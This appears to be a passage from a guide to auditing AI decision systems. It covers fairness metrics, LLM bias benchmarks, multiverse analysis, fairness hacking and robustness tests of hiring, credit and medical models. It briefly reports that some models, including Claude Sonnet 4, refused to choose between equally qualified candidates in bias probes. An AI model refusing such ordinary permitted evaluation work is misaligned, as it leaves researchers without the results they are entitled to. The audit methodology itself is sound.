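| Cut-off | Approved, A and B | Impact ratio | Demographic-parity gap | True-positive rates, A and B | False-positive rates, A and B | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 64 and 44 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.05 and 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 60 | 100 and 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 and 0.60 | 0.13 and 0.35 | 0.225 |
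| 50 | 152 and 142 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 |

At 70 the model fails the four-fifths rule but meets the lender's limit on equalized odds. At 60 it passes the four-fifths rule but exceeds the equalized odds limit. At 50 it passes both tests, but it also approves at least half of the people who default.

Some of this pattern is general. As a cut-off nears the point where everyone passes, every gap shrinks towards zero and the impact ratio approaches 1. As it nears the point where nobody passes, the gaps also shrink, but the ratio may not improve. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. A developer with a very selective product will therefore look better if bias is measured by the gap rather than the ratio.

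The proofs concern exact equality, so passing both tests at 50 does not contradict them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several conflicting metrics once small disparities were allowed. But moving the threshold does not always help. COMPAS had unequal error rates at every high-risk threshold that Chouldechova examined.

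### Real outcomes and matched cases

All the measures so far compare how different groups of actual applicants fare. A matched-case test, such as Barach's, changes only a name or another sign of group membership to test whether the system responds to the sign itself.

A matched-case test and an impact ratio can give different results without either being wrong. If a hiring model ignores names but marks down career breaks, and women in the applicant pool have more of them, changing the name on an application will not affect its score, but the model may still fail on the impact ratio. Conversely, a model might take five points off every woman's score in a pool where the women are on average five points stronger. The selection rates could then be equal, but a matched-case test would detect the deduction. Ferrara similarly warns about models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it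 on another, so that the effects cancel in the totals.

An outcome test gives limited evidence about causes. Anzenberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-405B had an impact ratio of 0.667 by race, and they attribute such results to bias inherent in the language models. Eightfold's own model scored the same applicants much more evenly, which suggests that the disparity was avoidable. But this comparison doesn't show whether the language models reacted to race, to something correlated with it, or to real differences in how well applicants fit the jobs.

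Outcome tests that use true-positive rates are also affected by errors in the record of who was qualified. Webster describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring, in which classifiers that looked unbiased on conventional metrics still had a 10% disparity once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the direction of the measured discrimination reversed.

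Matched cases avoid that problem, but the tester has to decide what to change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five language models to estimate salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten pairings of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male and female versions differed in names and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

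For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues tested four of the models by varying names and pronouns separately from gendered wording. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, gave estimates 0.41% lower when the name and pronouns were male, a difference that was not statistically significant. Male-coded wording raised its estimates by 1.03%. An auditor who swapped only names and pronouns would therefore have found no detectable gap in this model, while one who also swapped the wording would have found a gap in men's favour. Whether that gap counts as gender bias is a matter of judgement, since the wording can describe traits an employer might care about, such as decisiveness. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that names signalling race also signalled social class, so a name swap cannot separate the effects of race and class.

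Morla and colleagues also point out that comparing six scores with only two repeated runs can exaggerate bias. They gave language models hiring, lending and medical-triage cases in six versions and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between two identical runs. In an earlier draft, they found that the gap was about 2.4 times the noise and read this as substantial disparity. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. Dividing 2.4 by 2.25 gives 1.07, so the gap was barely larger than noise alone would produce. An auditor should compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs.

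The corrected spread can still miss a small, consistent effect. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, a test for consistent differences between groups found them in four hiring conditions where the spread, calculated from the same decisions, was no wider than the noise. White men's names scored lowest in all four.

### Ten instruments on ten models

Buyers increasingly ask which language model has the best fairness score. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested whether different instruments would lead to the same answer. They rebuilt ten instruments for measuring gender bias about occupations and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They tested every model through the same interface, with its randomness setting at zero. The instruments had 268 items in total, and the researchers converted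 the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the result favours men or matches stereotypes and a negative score means it favours women.

Eight of the ten instruments detected bias. The other two, the well-known BBQ and BiasAsker, detected almost none because most models now answer their direct questions with "unknown" or "equal".

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Average size of bias | Average direction | Resamples with the same direction |
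|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 100% |
| Hiring probe | Choose between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 100% |
| BiasLab | Accept or reject mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 95% |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 98% |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 100% |
| Reference Letters | Write a letter of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | 52% |
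| BOLD | Continue an open-ended text | 0.06 | −0.04 | 90% |
| Discrim-Eval | Answer yes or no about a person | 0.04 | 0.00 | 51% |

Guey and colleagues count an instrument as detecting bias if the sampling interval for the average size of the models' scores on it excludes zero. This test is lenient because the average ignores the sign of each score, so random noise alone would make it positive. The evidence is strong for the first five instruments, which also found a stable direction, and weak for the last three.

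The direction of gender bias depends on the test format. Models tend to follow stereotypes when they write freely or interpret a pronoun, but most favour women when they have to choose a candidate or take a side. A vendor could therefore truthfully report either result for the same model. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on hiring and found that results were further from the fair ideal when models scored and shortlisted candidates than when they compared candidates directly. The average disparity between demographic groups, however, was similar in both settings.

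To compare rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. With $m$ instruments ranking $n$ models, and $S$ as the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

In the version without ties, $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same rank total. For the eight instruments it was 0.07, with $p$ = 0.83. Shuffled rankings gave an average of 0.12, so the instruments agreed no better than chance. For example, Mistral Large had the most stereotyped score of the ten models on WinoBias, 0.83, but scored exactly zero on the hiring probe.

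This result could mean that the instruments measure different things, or that the ten models are so alike that each instrument's ranking is mostly noise. To separate the two explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. If similarity were the whole problem, the greater variety should have brought the rankings together. They measured each instrument's reliability by how consistently two halves of its items ranked the models, with 1 being perfect. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between instruments stayed low, both among all sixteen models ($W$ = 0.13) and among the six added models alone ($W$ = 0.11, $p$ = 0.68).

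Guey and colleagues conclude that the instruments probably measure different things, though they call this the better-supported reading rather than proof. The control is weaker than it first appears, because even if two instruments with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 measured exactly the same thing, their scores would correlate at only about 0.4, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The two most reliable instruments, WinoBias and the hiring probe, were also not run on the weaker models. The split in direction is better evidence, because noise would not produce firm results in one direction on several instruments and in the opposite direction on others.

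Each instrument had only 12 to 40 items. Guey and colleagues estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar would take about 38 items instead of 12 for the hiring probe, 248 instead of 40 for Marked Personas, and about 1,000 instead of 32 for BiasLab. The ranking test used only nine models, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates, and $W$ would have had to exceed about 0.23 to count as significant. The study therefore rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

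The pattern was largely the same for social class. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, and the rankings again did not agree ($W$ = 0.10). For age, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict ($W$ = 0.32, $p$ = 0.012), but only seven models had complete scores, and the result was no longer significant once the researchers removed the instruments that barely distinguished between models. Two of the models without complete scores had declined to choose a candidate by age. Guey and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting refusals alongside the bias score, since counting them as zero bias would reward a model for not answering.

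An auditor repeating a developer's test needs the same items, prompts and scoring rules. A good score on one instrument does not support a claim that a system is less biased than a competitor's.

### Running every defensible combination

Many choices in a bias test have no single right answer. Multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed after many published findings in their field failed to replicate, deals with them by trying all the reasonable options:

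1. List each choice that a competent tester could have made differently, such as how to group small minorities.
2. Write down the defensible options for each.
3. Run the test once for every combination.
4. Report the whole distribution of results, and which choices move it most.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness. They used US census data on people with low incomes to predict who had public health insurance. Nine decisions about data, model type and cut-off gave 61,440 model designs, whose equalized-odds gaps covered the full range from 0 to 1. How the data were split for training and testing, and the choice of cut-off, had the most influence.

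In the part most relevant to auditors, each model stayed fixed and only its evaluation changed. Testers could compare White people with everyone else or compare every racial group separately, keep or drop small groups, and test on any of seven populations, such as the whole test set or one county. These choices gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized-odds gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model had a gap of 0.638 under the main evaluation and zero under another.

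Those figures probably overstate how far honest testers would disagree, and are a better guide to the results a dishonest tester could produce. When Simson and colleagues compared racial groups separately, they took the largest gap between any two, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. One or two people can push such a group's error rate to 0 or 1. Some of the 28 evaluations also drop minority groups, a practice Simson and colleagues strongly discourage.

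Keita and colleagues used the same approach on their salary gaps in 2026. They combined three rules for which answers to keep, four salary caps, two ways of handling extreme values and two units of analysis, for 48 versions. The gap stayed positive in all 60 combinations of model, persona and racial group, which is good evidence that data cleaning did not create it. But a multiverse covers only the choices that researchers list, and these 48 versions did not vary the question put to the model. When they told GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, to judge by the name only, the gap rose from $899 to $1,774, although the model still received the full résumé.

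*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects, and that no single multiverse is the correct one. An auditor should leave out choices that the facts settle. If the lender uses a cut-off of 60, results at 50 describe a different policy. The share of combinations that pass depends on which options the auditor included, so it is not a probability. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) suggests instead using the combinations to identify the conditions under which a finding holds, weakens or reverses.

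Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their model designs was enough to identify the most important decisions, and re-evaluating a fixed model takes little computing.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

A tester who tries several metrics and reports only the convenient one can mislead without stating anything false. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a model on US survey data to predict how much health care people use, then calculated twelve metrics. Four indicated bias against White people and eight against Black people. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, and some differences may have been due to chance, but a tester could have supported either conclusion by choosing which metrics to report.

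A developer may want a pass, and an auditor who wants a striking finding can search for a failure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adds that reporting a single metric can hide a trade-off even when nobody intends to mislead.

Meding and Hagendorff also describe manipulation within one metric, by adding or removing the characteristics tested. The usual protection is to correct for the number of comparisons, as in the later pymetrics study. In Meding and Hagendorff's health data, the racial gap in error rates was 6.4 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.1, but the interval included zero after correction for all 134 characteristics in the data. A developer could therefore hide a racial gap by testing many characteristics that nobody asked about. The plan should fix the list of groups as well as the metric.

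A plan written in advance stops a tester from switching metrics once the results arrive, but a developer can still choose a favorable metric beforehand. The lender in the example may know from development work that its impact ratio is 0.90, and would readily commit to that measure. Even without running a test, a developer who knows the base rates can often guess which criterion will be hardest to meet. A plan is more convincing if someone other than the developer chooses the metric, or if the developer discloses its earlier test results.

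Simson and colleagues want the full set of results published, while Meding and Hagendorff prefer metrics that the tester has justified in advance. They argue that a long list of conflicting results can make any problem seem to depend on the choice of metric. An auditor can do both by naming one main metric, explaining why it was chosen, and reporting results for the others in an appendix.

### Testing the claim or testing its adequacy

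An auditor can reuse the developer's metric to check whether the reported figure is correct, or use a different metric to check whether that figure was enough to support the conclusion. Confusing these two checks leads to findings that are unfairly harsh or unfairly lenient. In the lender's case, re-performance would confirm the impact ratio of 0.90, and the auditor should say so. The equalized-odds gap of 0.225 is a separate finding about what the ratio does not measure, and it does not make the lender's report inaccurate.

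The lender could object that an auditor who keeps trying metrics will always find one that the system fails. Matsui Smola and Smola prove something close to this for criteria that check whether groups have the same average on some quantity calculated from people's data. If the groups' data differ at all, then however many of these checks a system passes, there is another that it fails. Passing a list of metrics therefore cannot certify a system as fair. The theorem does not show that every system is unfair in a meaningful sense, because the failed criterion might be one that nobody has reason to care about. An auditor therefore has to justify an extra metric by how people will use the system.

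*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives twelve criteria for choosing a fairness metric, including whether the data are biased, whether base rates are equal and which kind of error matters more. For software that flags patients for extra care, missing a sick person is usually the worse error, so the auditor should compare true-positive rates. Where the record of who was qualified is unreliable, selection rates and matched-case tests are safer. How often researchers use a metric is a poor guide to whether it suits an audit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 25 studies that used differences in selection rates or related measures and only two that used counterfactual fairness, the idea behind matched-case tests.

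The audit plan should include both a repeat of the developer's test and a test using another metric, each with its own criterion and conclusion. If there is time for only one, the auditor should repeat the developer's test when customers or regulators already rely on the reported figure. The auditor should use another metric when the figure is probably right but doesn't measure what those customers or regulators want to know.

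## Re-running a robustness test step by step

A robustness figure depends on what the tester changed and how hard the tester looked for a failure. If a hiring vendor reports that 98% of its software's decisions are stable, the figure could come from any of four tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Test | What the auditor changes | Measure | When the test is valid |
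|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Flip rate and spread of scores between runs | The system receives exactly the same input each time |
| Harmless change | File format, layout, wording or order | Flip rate compared with the original input | The change leaves the correct decision the same |
| New data | The place, period or population that the cases come from | Change in accuracy or in error rates | "Correct" means the same thing in both sets of data |
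| Worst case | Whatever is most likely to alter the decision, within set limits | Share of cases still decided correctly after every attempt | Each change stays within the limits and leaves the correct decision the same |

Measuring accuracy requires a record of the correct decisions. An auditor can calculate a flip rate without one, but a flip is not necessarily a mistake, since the new decision may be the right one.

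### Submitting the same input again

The auditor submits each saved input at least twice with the same settings and compares the results case by case. If an applicant has a probability $q$ of being selected on each run, two independent runs will give different results for that applicant with probability $2q(1-q)$. This probability is highest, at one half, for an applicant the system selects half the time.

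Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a simple version of this test on two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group ran the tests in January and February and published the results in July 2026. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), staff opened free-trial employer accounts, posted ten identical adverts for each of two jobs, and applied to each advert with the same résumé. They then sent the same résumé ten times to a single advert, in case the platforms treated the adverts differently.

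On Talenteria, the same résumé for a legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. Manatal gave one résumé for a technical job both 55% and 78%. Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, and two of the ten identical legal applications fell below that cut-off. If one submission in five falls below the cut-off, two submissions of the same résumé will get different decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

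Ten submissions are too few to estimate that rate precisely, because the sampling interval for two in ten is about 6% to 51%. But two different scores for the same file are enough to prove that the scoring is not fully repeatable.

The test also uncovered a fault in how Talenteria turned scores into decisions. Its automatic sorting rejected two technical applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left a legal application with a score of 7 unsorted. An auditor who inferred decisions from scores would have missed this, so auditors should record the decisions the system actually made.

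Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that human reviewers may also weigh the same résumé differently. The claim about human reviewers is plausible, but supporting it would require testing them on the same résumés. The company also said it had replaced its GPT-4 generation models with GPT-5 ones and that it releases a new version about once a month. The results therefore describe the product as it was in early 2026. Manatal did not respond.

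Auditors also have to make sure that supposedly identical inputs are identical. Privacy International's staff gave the same scripted answers in 16 of Talenteria's AI video interviews, and the legal candidate's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. However, the interviewing software asked different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated a question, so the sessions differed. The results show that the interview process as a whole is unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the scoring.

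Stable scores are not always a good sign either. Webster submitted identical résumés three times to 13 versions of eight AI platforms and measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between candidates}}{\text{variance between candidates} + \text{variance between runs}}$$

Ten of the 13 versions reached 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. The fast version of Grok reached only 0.083, although its repeated scores for the same résumé barely changed. It gave nearly all candidates similar scores, so the few differences between them were mostly noise.

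Webster also found that average scores shifted between runs in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job. In any test that compares original inputs with modified ones, if the auditor runs all the originals on Monday and all the modified versions on Thursday, a drift in the system will look like an effect of the modification. Running the two sets mixed together in random order avoids this problem.

### Changes that should not matter

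To repeat a developer's test of harmless changes, the auditor needs the modified files, or the code and settings that produced them. The procedure is then:

1. Run the originals twice to find out how many decisions flip without any change.
2. Check that each modified file still supports the same decision, before looking at any results.
3. Run the originals and the developer's modified files in mixed order.
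4. Count the flips by type of change, by direction and by group.
5. Make new modifications of the same types and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 5 is a new independent test. It guards against a developer who tuned the system on the very modifications it reports.

Step 2 is easy for file formats, because the auditor can extract the text from both files and compare it, but it is harder for rewording. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses a language model to reword résumés and instructs it to keep the qualifications equivalent, the length within about 10% and the number of roles the same. These limits are sensible, but the model can break them, so somebody still has to check the output.

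Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, automated the check. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one in the polished style of AI writing, and one with the kinds of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. A program then checked all 510 versions and rejected the five that had lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed how strong the candidate was meant to be.

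Six small open-weight language models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same occupation. When the presentation changed, between 28.5% and 45.6% of those comparisons came out differently. The best model put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of pairs, yet 29.6% of its comparisons flipped. For one model they broke the flips down by type of change:

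| Change | Flip rate, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Damaged layout | 47.2% |
| AI-style polish | 40.4% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullets | 38.0% |
| Extra wording | 25.2% |

An employer with a fixed cut-off would probably see lower figures than these. With six candidates per occupation, two at each of three levels, one pair in five is equally strong, so its order is arbitrary. A tie that becomes a narrow lead also counts as a flip. The models are also small by current standards. The method is more useful to an auditor than the exact rates, especially because it measures accuracy as well as stability. An old keyword-matching technique flipped only 4% of its comparisons, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in 49% of pairs.

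In medicine, an apparently irrelevant change can alter the correct decision. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) removes cases that involve pregnancy, ovarian cancer or prostate cancer before swapping patients' gender. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues rewrote patient descriptions by changing or removing gender, or by making the tone more emotional or more uncertain. To check whether the correct decision had changed, they had three physicians judge each version, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

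On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points across the four kinds of rewriting, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had selected the cases on which physicians were stable. The fall in the models' accuracy does not have this bias. If anything, it understates their instability, because wrong decisions that become right cancel out right ones that become wrong.

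The results table gives DeepSeek-R1-32B an average change of −14.2 points, but the changes for its three tasks (−0.7, −12.5 and −19.5) average −10.9. The first figure may be missing a digit, since −10.7 would make the average −14.2.

Some harmless changes, such as reordering the documents, do not alter their contents. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that the order of the résumés significantly altered a model's choice between two candidates. The auditor can test for this effect by running every pair in both orders.

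By contrast, one of Privacy International's comparisons would fail the validity check. Both platforms scored résumés written by ChatGPT above those written by staff, but the ChatGPT versions borrowed the wording of the job advert, left out the names of employers and universities, and contained unfilled placeholders. Because the content had changed, the higher scores are not evidence of instability, but they do suggest that the platforms reward matching words even when basic facts are missing.

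### How a 2% flip rate becomes 18%

Suppose an auditor rewords 1,000 résumés once each, and 20 decisions change. The flip rate is 2%. For a rate this close to zero, Wilson's formula gives a better interval than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. With $p$ for the flip rate, $n$ for the number of cases and $z$ = 1.96,

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

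The limits are 1.3% and 3.1%. If the contract allows a flip rate of up to 5%, the system passes comfortably.

Now suppose the auditor rewords each résumé in ten different ways and counts an applicant as unstable if any of the ten changes the decision. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of causing a flip, the share of unstable applicants is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.18$$

The system fails even though its behavior has not changed. With 50 attempts, the share would be 64%. This kind of figure can't be interpreted unless the report gives the number of attempts.

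The calculation assumes that every applicant is equally likely to flip on every attempt. In practice, flips tend to occur near the cut-off. Suppose each rewording moves a score by one point, up or down at random, and about 20 applicants fall within each point of the scale near the cut-off. Forty applicants are then close enough to cross the cut-off, and each rewording moves about half of them across, so the flip rate for a single attempt is again 2%. After ten attempts nearly all forty will have flipped at least once, but nobody else can flip, so the share of unstable applicants is 4%.

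Two systems with the same 2% flip rate can put different applicants at risk. One might reject only borderline applicants because of a rewording, while the other might reject anyone, including the strongest candidates. The auditor can tell the systems apart by recording which applicants' decisions flip on each attempt.

The verdict also depends on how heavy the rewording is and whether flips are counted by group. A heavier rewording that shifted scores by four points would move about 80 applicants across the cut-off. If 150 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority group that accounts for 14 of the original 20 flips, the group's flip rate is 9.3%, with an interval from 5.6% to 15.1%.

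| How the auditor tests and reports | Flips | Flip rate | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewording per applicant | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | Pass |
| Ten rewordings, averaged | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | Pass |
| Ten rewordings, any flip counts, risk spread evenly | About 183 of 1,000 | 18% | Fail |
| Ten rewordings, any flip counts, risk only near the cut-off | About 40 of 1,000 | 4% | Pass |
| One heavier rewording | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | Fail |
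| One rewording, minority group only | 14 of 150 | 9% | Fail |

Whether to average the flips or count any flip depends on the claim being tested. The average estimates how often wording alone would change the decision for an applicant who applies once. Counting any flip estimates how many applicants could get a different decision by trying several versions, which matters more if applicants can do this to get the decision they want. Reporting results by group matters whenever the developer also makes a claim about fairness.

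The auditor should compare all of these figures with the flip rate for unchanged résumés. If 1.5% of decisions flip when nothing changes, rewording accounts for little of the 2%. The chance of a random flip also grows with repeated attempts, so ten identical resubmissions would make 14% of applicants look unstable.

### The stability audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough outside test of this kind on commercial hiring tools. The auditors tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a candidate's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile and score traits such as dominance and steadiness numerically. They bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 in total, collected material from 94 graduate students at New York University, and ran the tests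 between November 2020 and September 2021.

The auditors took their definition of a harmless change from the vendors. Both products let an employer rank one candidate's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, so the vendors were treating the two kinds of document as interchangeable, whether or not a psychologist would. The auditors measured how closely the order of candidates held when the input changed, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. They adopted two standards from the psychological testing literature, a minimum of 0.90 for decisions about individuals and a desirable level of 0.95. The table gives the range of correlations across the traits each product scores.

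| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, run again at once | Identical scores | Above 0.95 |
| Nothing, run again about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |

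Crystal passed the repeat test perfectly but failed the file-format test. Two people had steadiness scores of about 30 with a plain-text résumé and about 60 with a PDF, while two others scored higher with plain text. The median score hardly changed, so comparing averages would have missed these differences.

The file-format row does not compare the products fairly, because the auditors compared PDF with plain text for Crystal but PDF with Word for Humantic AI, and plain text loses more of the layout. Some of Humantic AI's results also reflect two changes at once, because the auditors ran the résumés with and without a LinkedIn address about four months apart. The scores moved little in a month, so time alone probably does not explain correlations as low as 0.08.

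A system can also appear stable because it ignores the input, as Humantic AI did. When it received a résumé containing both an email address and a LinkedIn address, it linked the two permanently. From then on, any document with that email address produced the same personality profile, even a page that was blank apart from the address. An auditor who modified a résumé but kept the contact details might have recorded a flip rate of zero. Rhea and colleagues discovered the link early and removed the identifying details from the résumés in later Humantic AI tests.

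The verdict sometimes depended on the measure. After a month, all of Humantic AI's correlations were above 0.95, but its scores for openness had shifted significantly in one direction, so the auditors marked it as unstable. That shift would affect an employer who compares new candidates with old ones, but not one who ranks candidates scored on the same day.

The results also differed by group. Crystal's Steadiness score passed the 0.90 minimum for file format overall but fell below it among women. Humantic AI's correlation for extraversion after a month was 0.96 overall and 0.934 among the 33 people whose first language was not English. With so few people, the confidence interval around 0.934 runs from about 0.87 to 0.97, so the data do not establish that the product misses the 0.95 standard for this group.

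The audit has other limits. The participants were all students in technical subjects. The auditors tested personality scores, not the hiring decisions that employers based on them, so the correlations cannot be converted into flip rates. Humantic AI's staff noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The auditors declined in order to stay independent, but they could not rule out that the company changed its product in response to the audit.

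### Data from another place, period or population

When the test uses new data, the cases usually have no originals to compare them with, so the auditor can't calculate a flip rate. Instead, the auditor compares accuracy and error rates on the developer's data with those on the new data. This comparison is valid only if both datasets define "correct" the same way. If one lender counts a loan as bad after 30 days without payment and another after 90, accuracy can fall even though the model predicts the same behaviour equally well.

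Suppose a credit model is right about 900 of 1,000 borrowers in the developer's data, and about 430 of 500 borrowers from another region. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000}+\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500}} = 0.018$$

so the interval for the fall runs from 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The fall is probably real, but it could be trivial or serious.

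A drop in accuracy in a new region has two possible explanations. The first is a different mix of borrowers. Suppose the model is right about 95% of borrowers with long credit histories and 75% of those with short ones. If 75% of the developer's borrowers have long histories, overall accuracy is 90%. If only 55% of the new region's borrowers do, it is 86%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each type. The auditor can check for this by comparing accuracy within each type. If accuracy also falls within a type, the second explanation is probably true, which is that the model has learned patterns that do not hold in the new region.

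The model is right 86% of the time for the lender in the new region, whether or not the mix of borrowers explains the lower accuracy. The explanation matters for deciding what to fix and whether the developer's claim was wrong. The test result is consistent with a claim of 90% accuracy "on our 2025 borrowers" but contradicts a claim of 90% accuracy on borrowers in general.

Rhea and colleagues ran a version of this test over time, scoring the same participants' LinkedIn profiles twice, seven to ten months apart. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 for Crystal and from 0.23 to 0.77 for Humantic AI. Participants may have edited their profiles in the meantime, so the test did not hold the input constant. But the vendors sold the scores as measures of personality and set no limit on how long they remained valid, so an employer had no reason to expect the scores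 to change this way. The best-known tests on data from other places are external validations of medical models, which a later section covers.

### Searching for the worst case

A worst-case test measures what someone could achieve by trying to make the system fail. The auditor decides which parts of the input may change and by how much, chooses one or more search methods, and fixes the number of attempts. A case counts as robust only if no attempt makes the system fail. The auditor keeps each successful change and checks that it is valid.

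In credit scoring, whether a change is valid can depend on facts outside the data. The correct decision may change if an applicant's income really doubles, but not if the applicant types in twice the true income, because the chance of repayment stays the same. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, therefore limited their changes to fields that applicants can alter themselves. A search that also changed the credit bureau's records would find more failures, but few applicants could exploit the additional ones.

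In one study, researchers trained models on Lending Club loans to resist one kind of manipulation, then tested them against others. The training worked well against the manipulation it used and against related methods, which use gradients to find the most damaging direction, but it carried over poorly to random corruption of the data. A developer who trains and tests a model with the same kind of manipulation will therefore overstate how well it resists manipulation in general. Training on a mixture of manipulations gave the most balanced protection.

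A robustness test may be a worst-case test even if the report does not label it as one. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on a made-up credit model, which shows developers what the Singaporean foundation's testing software produces. It describes robustness as the ability to function "despite unexpected input" and gives accuracy as 50% on the original data and 26% on altered data. But the software alters the data to try to change the model's predictions, so the 26% does not estimate performance on ordinary messy inputs. The report calls the difference a "24.08% drop", which is correct in percentage points but amounts to nearly half of the original accuracy. To repeat such a result, an auditor would need the size of the changes, the search method and the number of attempts, as well as the two accuracy figures.

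### When repeating a weak test confirms an inflated figure

Computer-vision researchers learned how misleading a weak search can be. In the late 2010s they published many methods for protecting image classifiers against tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. They usually measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly after the tester tried to fool it. Each team generally chose and tuned its own test.

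Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-evaluated these defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four tests. Three use gradients in different ways. The fourth tries random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified, so it works even when gradients are useless. None needs tuning for a particular classifier, which removes one way to run a test badly. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four tests.

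Croce and Hein found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 classifiers without a random component. Their results section gives the one exception as 0.03 percentage points higher, though their introduction mentions two exceptions. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. They also tested six classifiers that use randomness, three of them under two different limits on the size of the changes. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

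Keeping the worst result from four tests differs from trying many metrics until one fails, because each success here is a specific altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone can check it. If the classifier has no randomness, a search can miss failures but can't produce false ones. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, and a lower figure from a valid test replaces a higher one. A classifier that uses randomness may get an image wrong by chance, so Croce and Hein averaged over five runs.

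Wang and Zhang reported 58.6% robust accuracy for a classifier. The weakest gradient-based test, run alone on that classifier, gave 59.1%, so an auditor who ran only that test would have confirmed the published figure to within a percentage point. The full set of tests gave 29.4%, half the published figure. This is lower than the result of any single test in the set because the classifier failed on different images in different tests.

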